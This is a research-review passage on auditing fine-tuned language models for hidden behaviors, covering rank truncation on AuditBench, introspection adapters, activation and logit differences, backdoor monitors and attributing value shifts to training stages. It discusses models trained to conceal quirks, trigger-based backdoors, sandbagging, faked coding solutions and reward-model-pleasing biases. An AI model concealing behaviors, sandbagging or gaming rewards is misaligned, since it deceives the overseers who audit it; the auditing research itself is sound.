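In a small AuditBench model built on Qwen3-14B, most of the matrices in the delta had stable ranks between 1 and 2. This motivated an audit called rank truncation, in which the auditor reduces each matrix in the delta to its strongest component, adds the result to the base model, and asks the model about its own quirks. Each of 56 truncated models answered 15 such questions. GPT-5 then made ten guesses from the answers, which were scored as in AuditBench. Over nine repeats, the method succeeded 85 to 98 percent of the time on document-trained models and 18 to 38 percent on conversation-trained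 ones. Comparing these rates directly with those of the AuditBench tools would be unfair, because the guesses came from a different and probably stronger model.

The experimenters suggest that the strongest piece holds the behavior and the weaker ones hold the concealment, so truncation removes the concealment. They say they haven't verified this and that there is no strong theoretical reason for gradient descent to sort behaviors into pieces.

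The sorting can fail even in simple cases. Suppose the behavior adds 3 units in one output direction whenever a certain input is present, and the concealment adds 1 unit in a different output direction for the same input. SVD merges the two into one piece with a singular value of √10, about 3.2. The stable rank is exactly 1, and truncation removes nothing. A low stable rank is therefore poor evidence that a delta holds only one behavior.

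Truncation also makes the whole weight change smaller, and that alone might weaken the concealment before it weakens the concealed behavior. Scaling down the full weight change by a similar amount would test this, but the experiment did not include that control.

The gap between the two kinds of model is easier to explain. Before any concealment training, the document-trained models confessed 59 percent of the time and the conversation-trained ones only 10.5 percent. Truncation can at best undo the concealment, so it won't help much if the model rarely confessed to begin with. The method also did badly on behaviors that appear only in narrow contexts, such as hiding messages in synthetic training data.

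#### A model with 52 biases

The experimenters also tried rank truncation on a model trained with 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One of these beliefs is that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, so the model adds chocolate where it doesn't belong. The strongest piece alone revealed none of the 52. Keeping two pieces revealed three, and keeping three pieces also revealed three, though by then the investigator had begun to suspect that reward models were involved. (With ten guesses, it could have found ten at most.)

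This model's stable ranks were much higher than those of the AuditBench models, which fits the idea that more behaviors take up more pieces. But its training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the number of behaviors.

Even a single behavior may lie outside the strongest piece. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) studied models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. In one of these models, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so rank-one truncation would have discarded it.

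Zhong and Raghunathan kept the 20 strongest directions from each matrix they examined and used them for monitoring. Their monitor records how closely the model's internal states normally line up with each direction, and flags any prompt or answer that falls outside the usual range. In eight of nine setups, it flagged 93 to 100 percent of answers to prompts with a trigger. In the ninth it flagged two-thirds, apparently because the trigger words were common in ordinary traffic. The false alarm rate on normal conversations stayed below 1 percent. The monitor can catch a backdoor in use, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't use it to rule one out before release.

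### Training a model to describe its own changes

SVD gives an auditor directions that someone still has to interpret. Another approach is to train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its changes in words. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 small LoRAs, each of which made the model favor one topic, but only after a secret code. They trained a reporting adapter on all but 100 of these. On the remaining 100, the adapter's answers for one of their models scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 for simply asking the model. But an adapter trained to name hidden topics was essentially useless for summarizing news stories that a LoRA had taught, and vice versa.

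Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make such reports work on unfamiliar behaviors. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune many copies of one base model, each with a known behavior. The adapter they used on AuditBench drew on nearly 600 such copies, with behaviors ranging from harmless quirks to backdoors.
2. Train a single LoRA, the introspection adapter, on top of all these copies. With the adapter attached, each copy learns to describe its own behavior when asked a general question about itself.
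3. Collect the adapter's reports on copies it hasn't seen, and use preference optimization to favor accurate reports over invented ones.
4. Attach the adapter to a new fine-tune of the same base model and ask what is unusual about it.

With this tool, the AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59 percent of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53 percent for the next-best tool and 44 percent for the best tool that uses the model's internals. But Sheshadri and colleagues themselves report 58.0 percent for their best tool, so the lead may be only about one percentage point. The adapter also produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

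On the model with 52 biases, the adapter reported 16 of them over 100 questions, which rank-one truncation could not do. Without the adapter, the model reported 2. The adapter found this many even though most of its training models had just one behavior to report. It never reported the goal behind the biases, which was to please reward models.

#### False reports

The reports are often wrong. Shenoy and colleagues found that the adapter tends to produce reports of nonexistent behaviors that resemble those in its training set, especially when attached to the base model. They also tested it on two models that a red team had trained to deliberately underperform, or sandbag. With the adapter attached, 33.0 percent of these models' answers described some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8 percent of answers from AuditBench models that didn't sandbag. The descriptions also got the details wrong,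 typically mentioning passwords and question types from the adapter's training data.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found even greater variation in an outside test, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. They tested an introspection adapter on seven fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B that had a hidden behavior and one that did not. The rate at which the adapter reported the right behavior ranged from 100 percent to zero, depending on the model. Where it never reported the right behavior, it reported a wrong one more than 95 percent of the time. Because the adapter gives a confident description whether it is right or wrong, an auditor with one unfamiliar model could not easily tell whether to believe it.

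Kutsyk and Zieliński's alternative trains a new reporting adapter for each model. It takes the average difference between the model's internal states on its fine-tuning data and on neutral prompts, then trains the adapter to keep that direction active while the model answers questions about itself. The method produced some true reports for each of the seven behaviors and roughly halved the rate of invented ones. However, it needs the fine-tuning data, which a developer's staff would have but an outside auditor might not.

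*Did you lie?* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B, the model used in most of these audits, gives unreliable answers about itself both before and after it is trained to pursue a hidden objective. This may explain some of the trouble with these audits, because even a sound method could fail if it depends on the model's self-reports.

#### Behaviors the base model already has

An introspection adapter learns to report differences from a base model, so it might overlook behaviors the base model already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviors: giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. When they added the behaviors after training the adapter, it reported them in 22 and 26 percent of answers, respectively. When the base model had the behavior throughout the adapter's training, the rates fell to 8 and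 10 percent. Without an adapter, the models never reported either behavior.

The adapter still picked up something, which surprised the researchers, but a drop of more than half matters for values that a model partly learned in pretraining. A weight delta from later training doesn't contain what the model learned in pretraining, so SVD can't find it there either.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

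An auditor may be able to learn what a model was fine-tuned on without relying on the model's descriptions of itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded their internal states on the first five tokens (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). The average difference between the two models revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "Culinary." Adding it to the model's internal states made the model mention baking in answers about other subjects.

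An AI agent given these results and five chances to question the models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of 33 model organisms. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the differences did so in 39 percent. The agent with access identified the details in only 30 percent.

Minder and colleagues regard this as a warning about model organisms more than as a success for auditing. They suspect overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes internally whatever the prompt. When they removed the difference from the fine-tuned models' internal states, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace substantially, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts,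 the agents mostly failed. The kind of broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

So audits that succeed on narrowly trained models may fail on models in real products, which developers train on many subjects at once. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this objection applies to AuditBench. It also applies to rank truncation, which did best on models trained on thousands of documents about one behavior.

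*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of what mixing hides by comparing the two models' output scores on ordinary text and counting which words the fine-tuned model favors most often. This did better than the activation method at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. On the model with 52 biases, the favored words related to at least a third of the biases. This result is weaker than it may sound, because a word such as "chocolate" points to a subject without revealing what the model does about it, and Kocher and colleagues knew the list of biases when they matched words to it.

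They also analyzed a model trained on two subjects at once, cakes and code comments. A method that groups words by how often they rise together produced one cluster for baking and another for coding, with a stray "Cake" in the coding cluster. Another cluster held fragments of words in capital letters from the training documents' headings. The auditor could separate the two subjects even though the developer had not stored them separately, but also had to recognize that the capitals were irrelevant.

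For behaviors that nobody planted, the best evidence comes from a method that doesn't use a weight delta. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behavior while updating only a small fraction of the parameters. A model that already has the behavior in some hidden form should learn it more easily. They tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5 percent of an adapter's parameters produced 64 percent as much of this behavior as training all of them. Training 5 percent produced neither of two behaviors that an earlier search had failed to find in the model, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs. The auditor has to suspect the right behavior first, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with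 others in a realistic audit.

### Would one behavior per adapter make these audits easier?

Keeping each behavior in its own adapter would probably make auditing easier for behaviors with a recognizable subject. This is an inference, because none of these studies trained the same behaviors both separately and together and then compared the audits. Narrow training leaves the clearest traces, and rank-one truncation worked well on many AuditBench models with one behavior each but found nothing in the model with 52. The objection that narrow fine-tunes are unrealistic would also be much weaker, because a developer who kept one behavior per adapter would be producing them.

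Separation alone doesn't guarantee a successful audit. The conversation-trained AuditBench models also have one behavior each, but truncation succeeded on at most 38 percent of them. Separation isn't always necessary either. Kocher and colleagues separated two subjects in a mixed delta, and an introspection adapter reported 16 of the 52 biases.

Inspecting the weight change is likely to reveal less about values than about quirks. Good training data for honesty would have no recurring subject, like cakes, for the model to overfit to. Developers would also want to mix in ordinary data to protect the model's other abilities, which would weaken the trace further. An honesty adapter might then look more like the weight change from chat training, which the activation method barely detected.

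The more dependable gain is probably that an auditor with a labeled refusal adapter can run any prompt with and without it and see what changes, without guessing which singular direction holds refusal. In AuditBench, detaching the concealment LoRA would do exactly what rank truncation is meant to do. But a developer who wanted to hide a behavior could merge the adapters first, and comparing adapters one at a time would miss any behavior that appears only in one of the many possible combinations.

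Someone could test the inference with the training data that Sheshadri and colleagues released for AuditBench. They would train several of the 14 behaviors into one adapter and the same behaviors into separate adapters, using the same data and concealment training, then give both versions to the same investigator.

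## Tracing a behavior to a training stage

After an audit finds an unwanted behavior, the developer usually wants to know which part of training produced it. The basic method, which needs no special storage, is to save a checkpoint after every stage, run the same test on each one, and look for the stage where the behavior's rate changes. For example, sycophantic agreement in OLMo-3-7B doubled after its DPO stage. A stronger version adds training runs that leave out a stage or change the order. For rare behaviors, a tester needs about 600 prompts per checkpoint to have a good chance of telling a 2 percent rate from a 5 percent one.

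A behavior can first appear in a checkpoint from a later stage than the one that caused it. Hahm and colleagues' models did not discourage people from having friends until fine-tuning taught them the duck style, but earlier training documents had linked that style to the behavior. Someone comparing checkpoints would have attributed the behavior to the duck style.

The test may also fail on the earlier checkpoint. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave opinion questions to three base models, which chose the first option listed at least 94.9 percent of the time. These answers don't measure the models' opinions, so any leaning from pretraining would have become measurable only after fine-tuning.

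In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked sycophancy and repetitive looping through post-training. They identified the units whose activity correlated with each behavior and fitted a small subspace to that activity. Supervised fine-tuning moved the subspace substantially, while reward-based training mostly left it in place and changed how often the model entered it or how strongly it affected the output. If this holds generally, even a real rise in sycophancy during reinforcement learning may rely on a mechanism that existed before that stage.

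### Counting a stage first or last

Suppose a base model flatters users with falsehoods on 2 percent of test prompts. The rate is 10 percent after training stage A alone, 5 percent after stage B alone, and 40 percent after both. A contributes 8 points if it is counted before B and 35 points if it is counted after. B likewise contributes 3 points if counted first and 30 if counted second. The 8 points are A's effect on the base model, and the 35 points are the increase the developer would have avoided by skipping A and keeping B.

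Saved checkpoints cover only the order in which A and B were actually run. If A ran before B, the developer has the figures 2, 10 and 40 percent, and would attribute 30 of the 38 points to B. To get the 5 percent figure, the developer would need to do another training run.

Averaging over the two orders gives A 21.5 points and B 16.5, for a total of 38. These averages are Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. The rule is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't show the interaction between the stages. Separately, the stages add 8 and 3 points, which would give a rate of 13 percent after both if the effects were additive. The other 27 points appear only when both stages have run, and averaging gives half of them to each. Two stages that didn't interact, one adding 21.5 points and the other 16.5, would get the same scores, but skipping A would then leave a rate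 of 18.5 percent instead of the 5 percent it leaves here.

Even the size of the interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. A alone multiplies the rate by 5, and B alone multiplies it by 2.5. If the two effects simply multiplied, the rate after both would be 25 percent, which leaves only 15 points unexplained.

Two optional stages need four models for a full comparison. Six need 64, or 1,957 if every order counts as well.

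### Opinions learned during post-training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, applied the checkpoint method to opinions. They post-trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and put 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, to checkpoints saved during training. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or took no side. They averaged these judgments over each topic's questions and treated the result as the model's value on that topic. This definition is narrow but easy to track.

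Supervised fine-tuning changed these averages quickly. When Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 points and nearly peaked within the first 9 percent of training steps. With Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the neutral share hardly moved and supportive answers rose by 15 points. Both results match the data, since 72 percent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive, although nobody had assembled either dataset to teach opinions. Because both runs started from the same base model, comparing them gives better evidence about the cause than a series of checkpoints from one run.

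Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference-optimization algorithms (PPO, DPO and SimPO) with two standard datasets. They describe the further change as minimal, but it was sizable in some cases. On climate change, supportive answers rose by 27 points with SimPO and 20 with PPO, more than the 15-point change from Alpaca on immigration.

They explain the generally small changes by the data. In standard preference datasets, the preferred and rejected answers mostly take the same side and differ in style. To test this, they generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With the supportive answers preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points in Llama-3-3B, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO left it unchanged. PPO penalizes departures from the fine-tuned model, and weakening that penalty allowed larger shifts. So it would be a mistake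 to conclude that preference optimization can't change values. With the usual data it often doesn't. (Bhatia and colleagues cite a later post that reports a similar pattern for safety properties in Google's Gemini.)

#### Five training paths

Liu and colleagues varied both the data and the sequence of stages. They took survey questions to which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers, and trained models on paraphrases of half the questions. They varied the share of training examples with the first group's answer from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. Each of the three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, went through five training paths. The paths used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that GRAFT also used. In the main comparison, every stage before the last had balanced data.

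Their agreement score is the share of answers matching the first group's majority, among answers that match one group's majority. After supervised fine-tuning on 60 percent Democratic answers, Llama scored 72 percent. Liu and colleagues call the excess over the training share, here 12 points, amplification. The table shows average amplification across the three models and three pairs of groups, for questions paraphrased in the training data.

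| Training path | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 points |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 points |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 points |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 points |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 points |

Amplification occurred in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, group pair and path. On questions outside the training data, the models leaned the same way as the mixture, but usually less strongly.

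Some of the amplification comes from the scoring, which counts only the most likely answer. A model that gave every Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 and every Republican answer 0.4 would therefore score 100 percent. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, amplification shrank but didn't disappear. It shrank most for SFT alone.

The last two paths contain the same three stages in a different order and average 4.4 and 12.9 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes the model more confident, so the answers GRPO samples tend to agree and GRPO has little to learn from comparing them. DPO learns from fixed pairs and works just as well after GRPO. An auditor measuring DPO's contribution to amplification would therefore get a different result for each path.

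#### Removing an earlier leaning

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on each of the eleven party mixtures, then tested what further training would bring the models back to parity. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data worked for every model, including one trained on only one party's answers. DPO on balanced data left the models close to their earlier leaning. The model trained only on Republican answers needed 70 percent Democratic DPO data to reach rough parity. GRPO did not bring that model to parity even with purely Democratic data, presumably because a model that samples only Republican answers always receives the same reward.

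Combining DPO and GRPO after the first stage generally made the leaning harder to remove. On the path that ended with GRPO, 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the Qwen models and 8 of the OLMo models never reached parity, whatever the final mixture. This path also had the least amplification, so a sequence of stages can follow its own data most closely and still preserve the most from earlier training.

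The training method may not be the only reason for these differences. Liu and colleagues used a learning rate 40 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for DPO and GRPO. Different methods do call for different learning rates, but the experiment can't show how much of supervised fine-tuning's ability to overwrite a leaning comes from the method and how much from the higher learning rate.

#### Models with the same score and different histories

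If a training stage caused a leaning, shrinking that stage's weight change should weaken the leaning. Liu and colleagues tested this by halving the weight change from the final stage, a milder method related to task-vector negation. Using 297 checkpoints from each base model, they counted how often an answer flipped from the favored group's majority answer to the other group's.

Where later stages had kept the first stage's leaning, only 2 to 3 percent of answers flipped, as expected, because the leaning was already there before the last stage. Where later stages had changed the leaning, 32 to 38 percent flipped. The most informative cases are Llama models that a first stage had made Republican and a second had made Democratic. Halving the second stage's weight change flipped 38 percent of the answers back if that stage was supervised fine-tuning, and 94 percent if it was DPO.

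The effects of other interventions also depended on a model's training history. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on just 40 examples of the opposing group's answers. In Qwen, 20 percent of answers flipped where later stages had kept the original leaning and 55 percent where they had changed it. In OLMo, the figures were 26 and 64 percent. A prompt telling the model to disregard its instructions and give the opposing answer flipped 33 percent of answers in Llama models whose first stage had been neutral, but only 5 to 7 percent in those whose first stage had been one-sided. An auditor who tested only the final checkpoints' opinions would not see these differences.

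#### Preferences without opinions in the data

A model can also acquire a preference during a training stage whose data contain no opinions. Liu and colleagues had pairs of Llama models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests of reasoning, general knowledge and mathematics. They then used these models as teachers, training smaller student models on their answers. The students leaned slightly toward their teachers' preferences. The average gap between students of opposite teachers was 3.6 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.5 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.6 for OLMo-2-1B, compared with 62.8 points between the teachers.

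These effects are small. With 52 to 100 survey questions in each test set, 1.5 points is about one question, although each figure averages 45 pairs of students. They had the same direction for every task, group pair and training path. Such effects make tracing harder because an auditor could correctly identify the stage, read all of its data and find only mathematics problems.

### Traits from a small part of one stage

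A training stage is often too broad to explain a behavior. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all its training data. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 940,000 prompts from many sources, and the model picked up accidental patterns from some of them. About 250 examples taught it to correct questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the model wrongly replied that he hadn't.

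To trace such failures, Murray and colleagues had a language model write short descriptions of every training prompt and answer. Their tool finds the training answers most similar to the faulty one and counts the features shared by those answers' prompts. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used elaborate vocabulary. Of the 1,000 closest matches, 831 had prompts with such vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 percent of those uses were in a single coding dataset.

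A correlation like this only suggests a cause, so for the invention questions the researchers retrained models on altered data. Removing the false-premise examples, or adding questions about real inventions with correct answers, made the models reject true facts less often, while they still rejected more than 90 percent of the false ones. The 250 examples belonged to a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that taught the model to push back against users. Leaving out the rest of that dataset also made the models reject fewer true facts, so sources within one stage can interact much as A and B did in the invented example.

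The traits generally persisted through later training stages. Murray and colleagues compared Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some traits became stronger and others weaker, and the researchers found no way to predict which. They call this evidence preliminary, and their retraining experiments didn't include the full reinforcement learning pipeline. A developer who saw a trait grow during DPO and searched only the DPO data for its source could still easily miss the examples that taught it.

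### Size of a stage's weight change

It would be convenient if the stage that changed the weights most were also the one that changed behavior most. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, shows why this doesn't follow. The paper defines a quantity called leverage:

leverage = output change from the stage's weight delta / output change from a random delta of equal size

Output change here is the KL divergence between the next-word probabilities before and after a very small step in the given direction, averaged over a sample of text. For small steps, the divergence grows with the square of the step size, so doubling the step size quadruples both numbers and leaves their ratio unchanged. A leverage of 1 means the delta's direction affects the outputs no more than a random one does.

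The table gives the results for released 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the Olmo-3, Tülu-3 and Zephyr families. Distance is the size of the weight delta as a percentage of the size of the starting weights.

| Stage | Distance | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches of pretraining | 37–38% | 0.78–0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning directly from the base | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
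| Reinforcement learning after DPO | 0.07–0.11% | 410–665 |
| DPO | 0.04–0.14% | 378–22,570 |

In Olmo-3's Instruct model, supervised fine-tuning probably changed the outputs more in total than DPO did. It moved the weights 183 times as far, and since the effect grows with the square of the distance, it would have changed the outputs about 34,000 times as much if the two stages had equal leverage. DPO had about 1,080 times the leverage, enough to rank first on that measure alone, which reduces the ratio to roughly 30. This ratio is a rough estimate because the random baseline differs between the two starting checkpoints and the small-step formula is unreliable for a change of 16 percent.

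A stage's leverage also depends on how far training moves the weights and on the training recipe. In Shiromani's own runs with standard losses, leverage fell as supervised fine-tuning or DPO moved the weights farther. In a half-billion-parameter model whose weights had moved 0.1 percent, DPO had only two to four times the leverage of supervised fine-tuning. At the same distance from the same 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 checkpoint, DPO had a leverage of about 1,490 with the published recipe and about 270 with a plainer one. Most of that difference came from the form of the loss combined with a larger batch size.

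The more serious limitation for tracing a value is that leverage measures change on a general mixture of web text, chat, mathematics and code. A stage that changed the model's tone everywhere could therefore have very high leverage without affecting its honesty.

The direction of a weight change doesn't identify the kind of training that produced it, at least by the measure in *The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026). The measure is the share of a weight change that lies along the 50 directions in which a layer's inputs vary most, compared with the share for a random change. In the matrices that attention uses to match words with each other, alignment training put about twice the random share along those directions, and late pretraining of the small model Pythia-410M put 3.3 times. Ruscio and Thompson also trained three copies of one Pythia checkpoint, one each on ordinary text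 prediction, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and the shares were 6.9, 3.5 and 3.7 times random, respectively. Their explanation is that the gradient for these matrices is a sum of terms that each contain an input, and the inputs are concentrated in the same directions whatever the training objective.

The same measurements show why it helps to save a checkpoint after every stage. In OLMo-2-7B, the ratio was 1.71 for the change from the base model to the fine-tuned model and 1.70 for the change from the base model to the DPO model. DPO's effect is hard to see in those two ratios, but the ratio for the change from the fine-tuned model to the DPO model was 2.67, which an auditor could not have measured without the checkpoint between the two stages.

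### Adding an adapter for each stage

Training each stage into its own adapter would not give an auditor a new kind of information, because subtracting consecutive checkpoints already gives a separate weight delta for each stage. If stage B follows stage A, an auditor with checkpoints from before A, after A and after B can add B's delta to the base model, which is equivalent to detaching A's adapter. Adapters do make such tests much easier, because one running model can switch between subsets of stages without loading another full set of weights.

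Detaching A's adapter does not recreate the model that B would have produced alone, because B's adapter was trained with A's attached, as in the one-weight example. In the invented example, training B alone produces a model that flatters on 5 percent of prompts, but the model with A detached might flatter on 1 percent or 30 percent. If the rate stayed at 30 percent, the auditor would know that the flattery no longer needed A's adapter, but would have to train B again from the base to find out whether the flattery would have developed without A.

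An adapter for a whole training stage would not single out Tülu 3's 250 examples. Singling them out would require a separate adapter for each data source, which may not be possible with a combined reward like the one used for the GPT-4o update.

Training a stage as an adapter could also change what the model learns from it. This does not seem to be a problem for amplification. Liu and colleagues trained their main models with LoRA, but they still saw amplification when they updated all the weights of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

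Retraining is sometimes practical. Shiromani repeated OLMo-2-1B's DPO stage twice from its published recipe, and each run took 8.6 hours on two GPUs. Both ended within 1 percent of the original's distance and 4 percent of its leverage, though Shiromani didn't compare specific behaviors. For a much larger model, a developer could detach each stage's adapter in turn, find the stages whose removal changes the behavior most, and retrain without those. This would miss cases where two stages each taught the same behavior, since detaching either one might change little.
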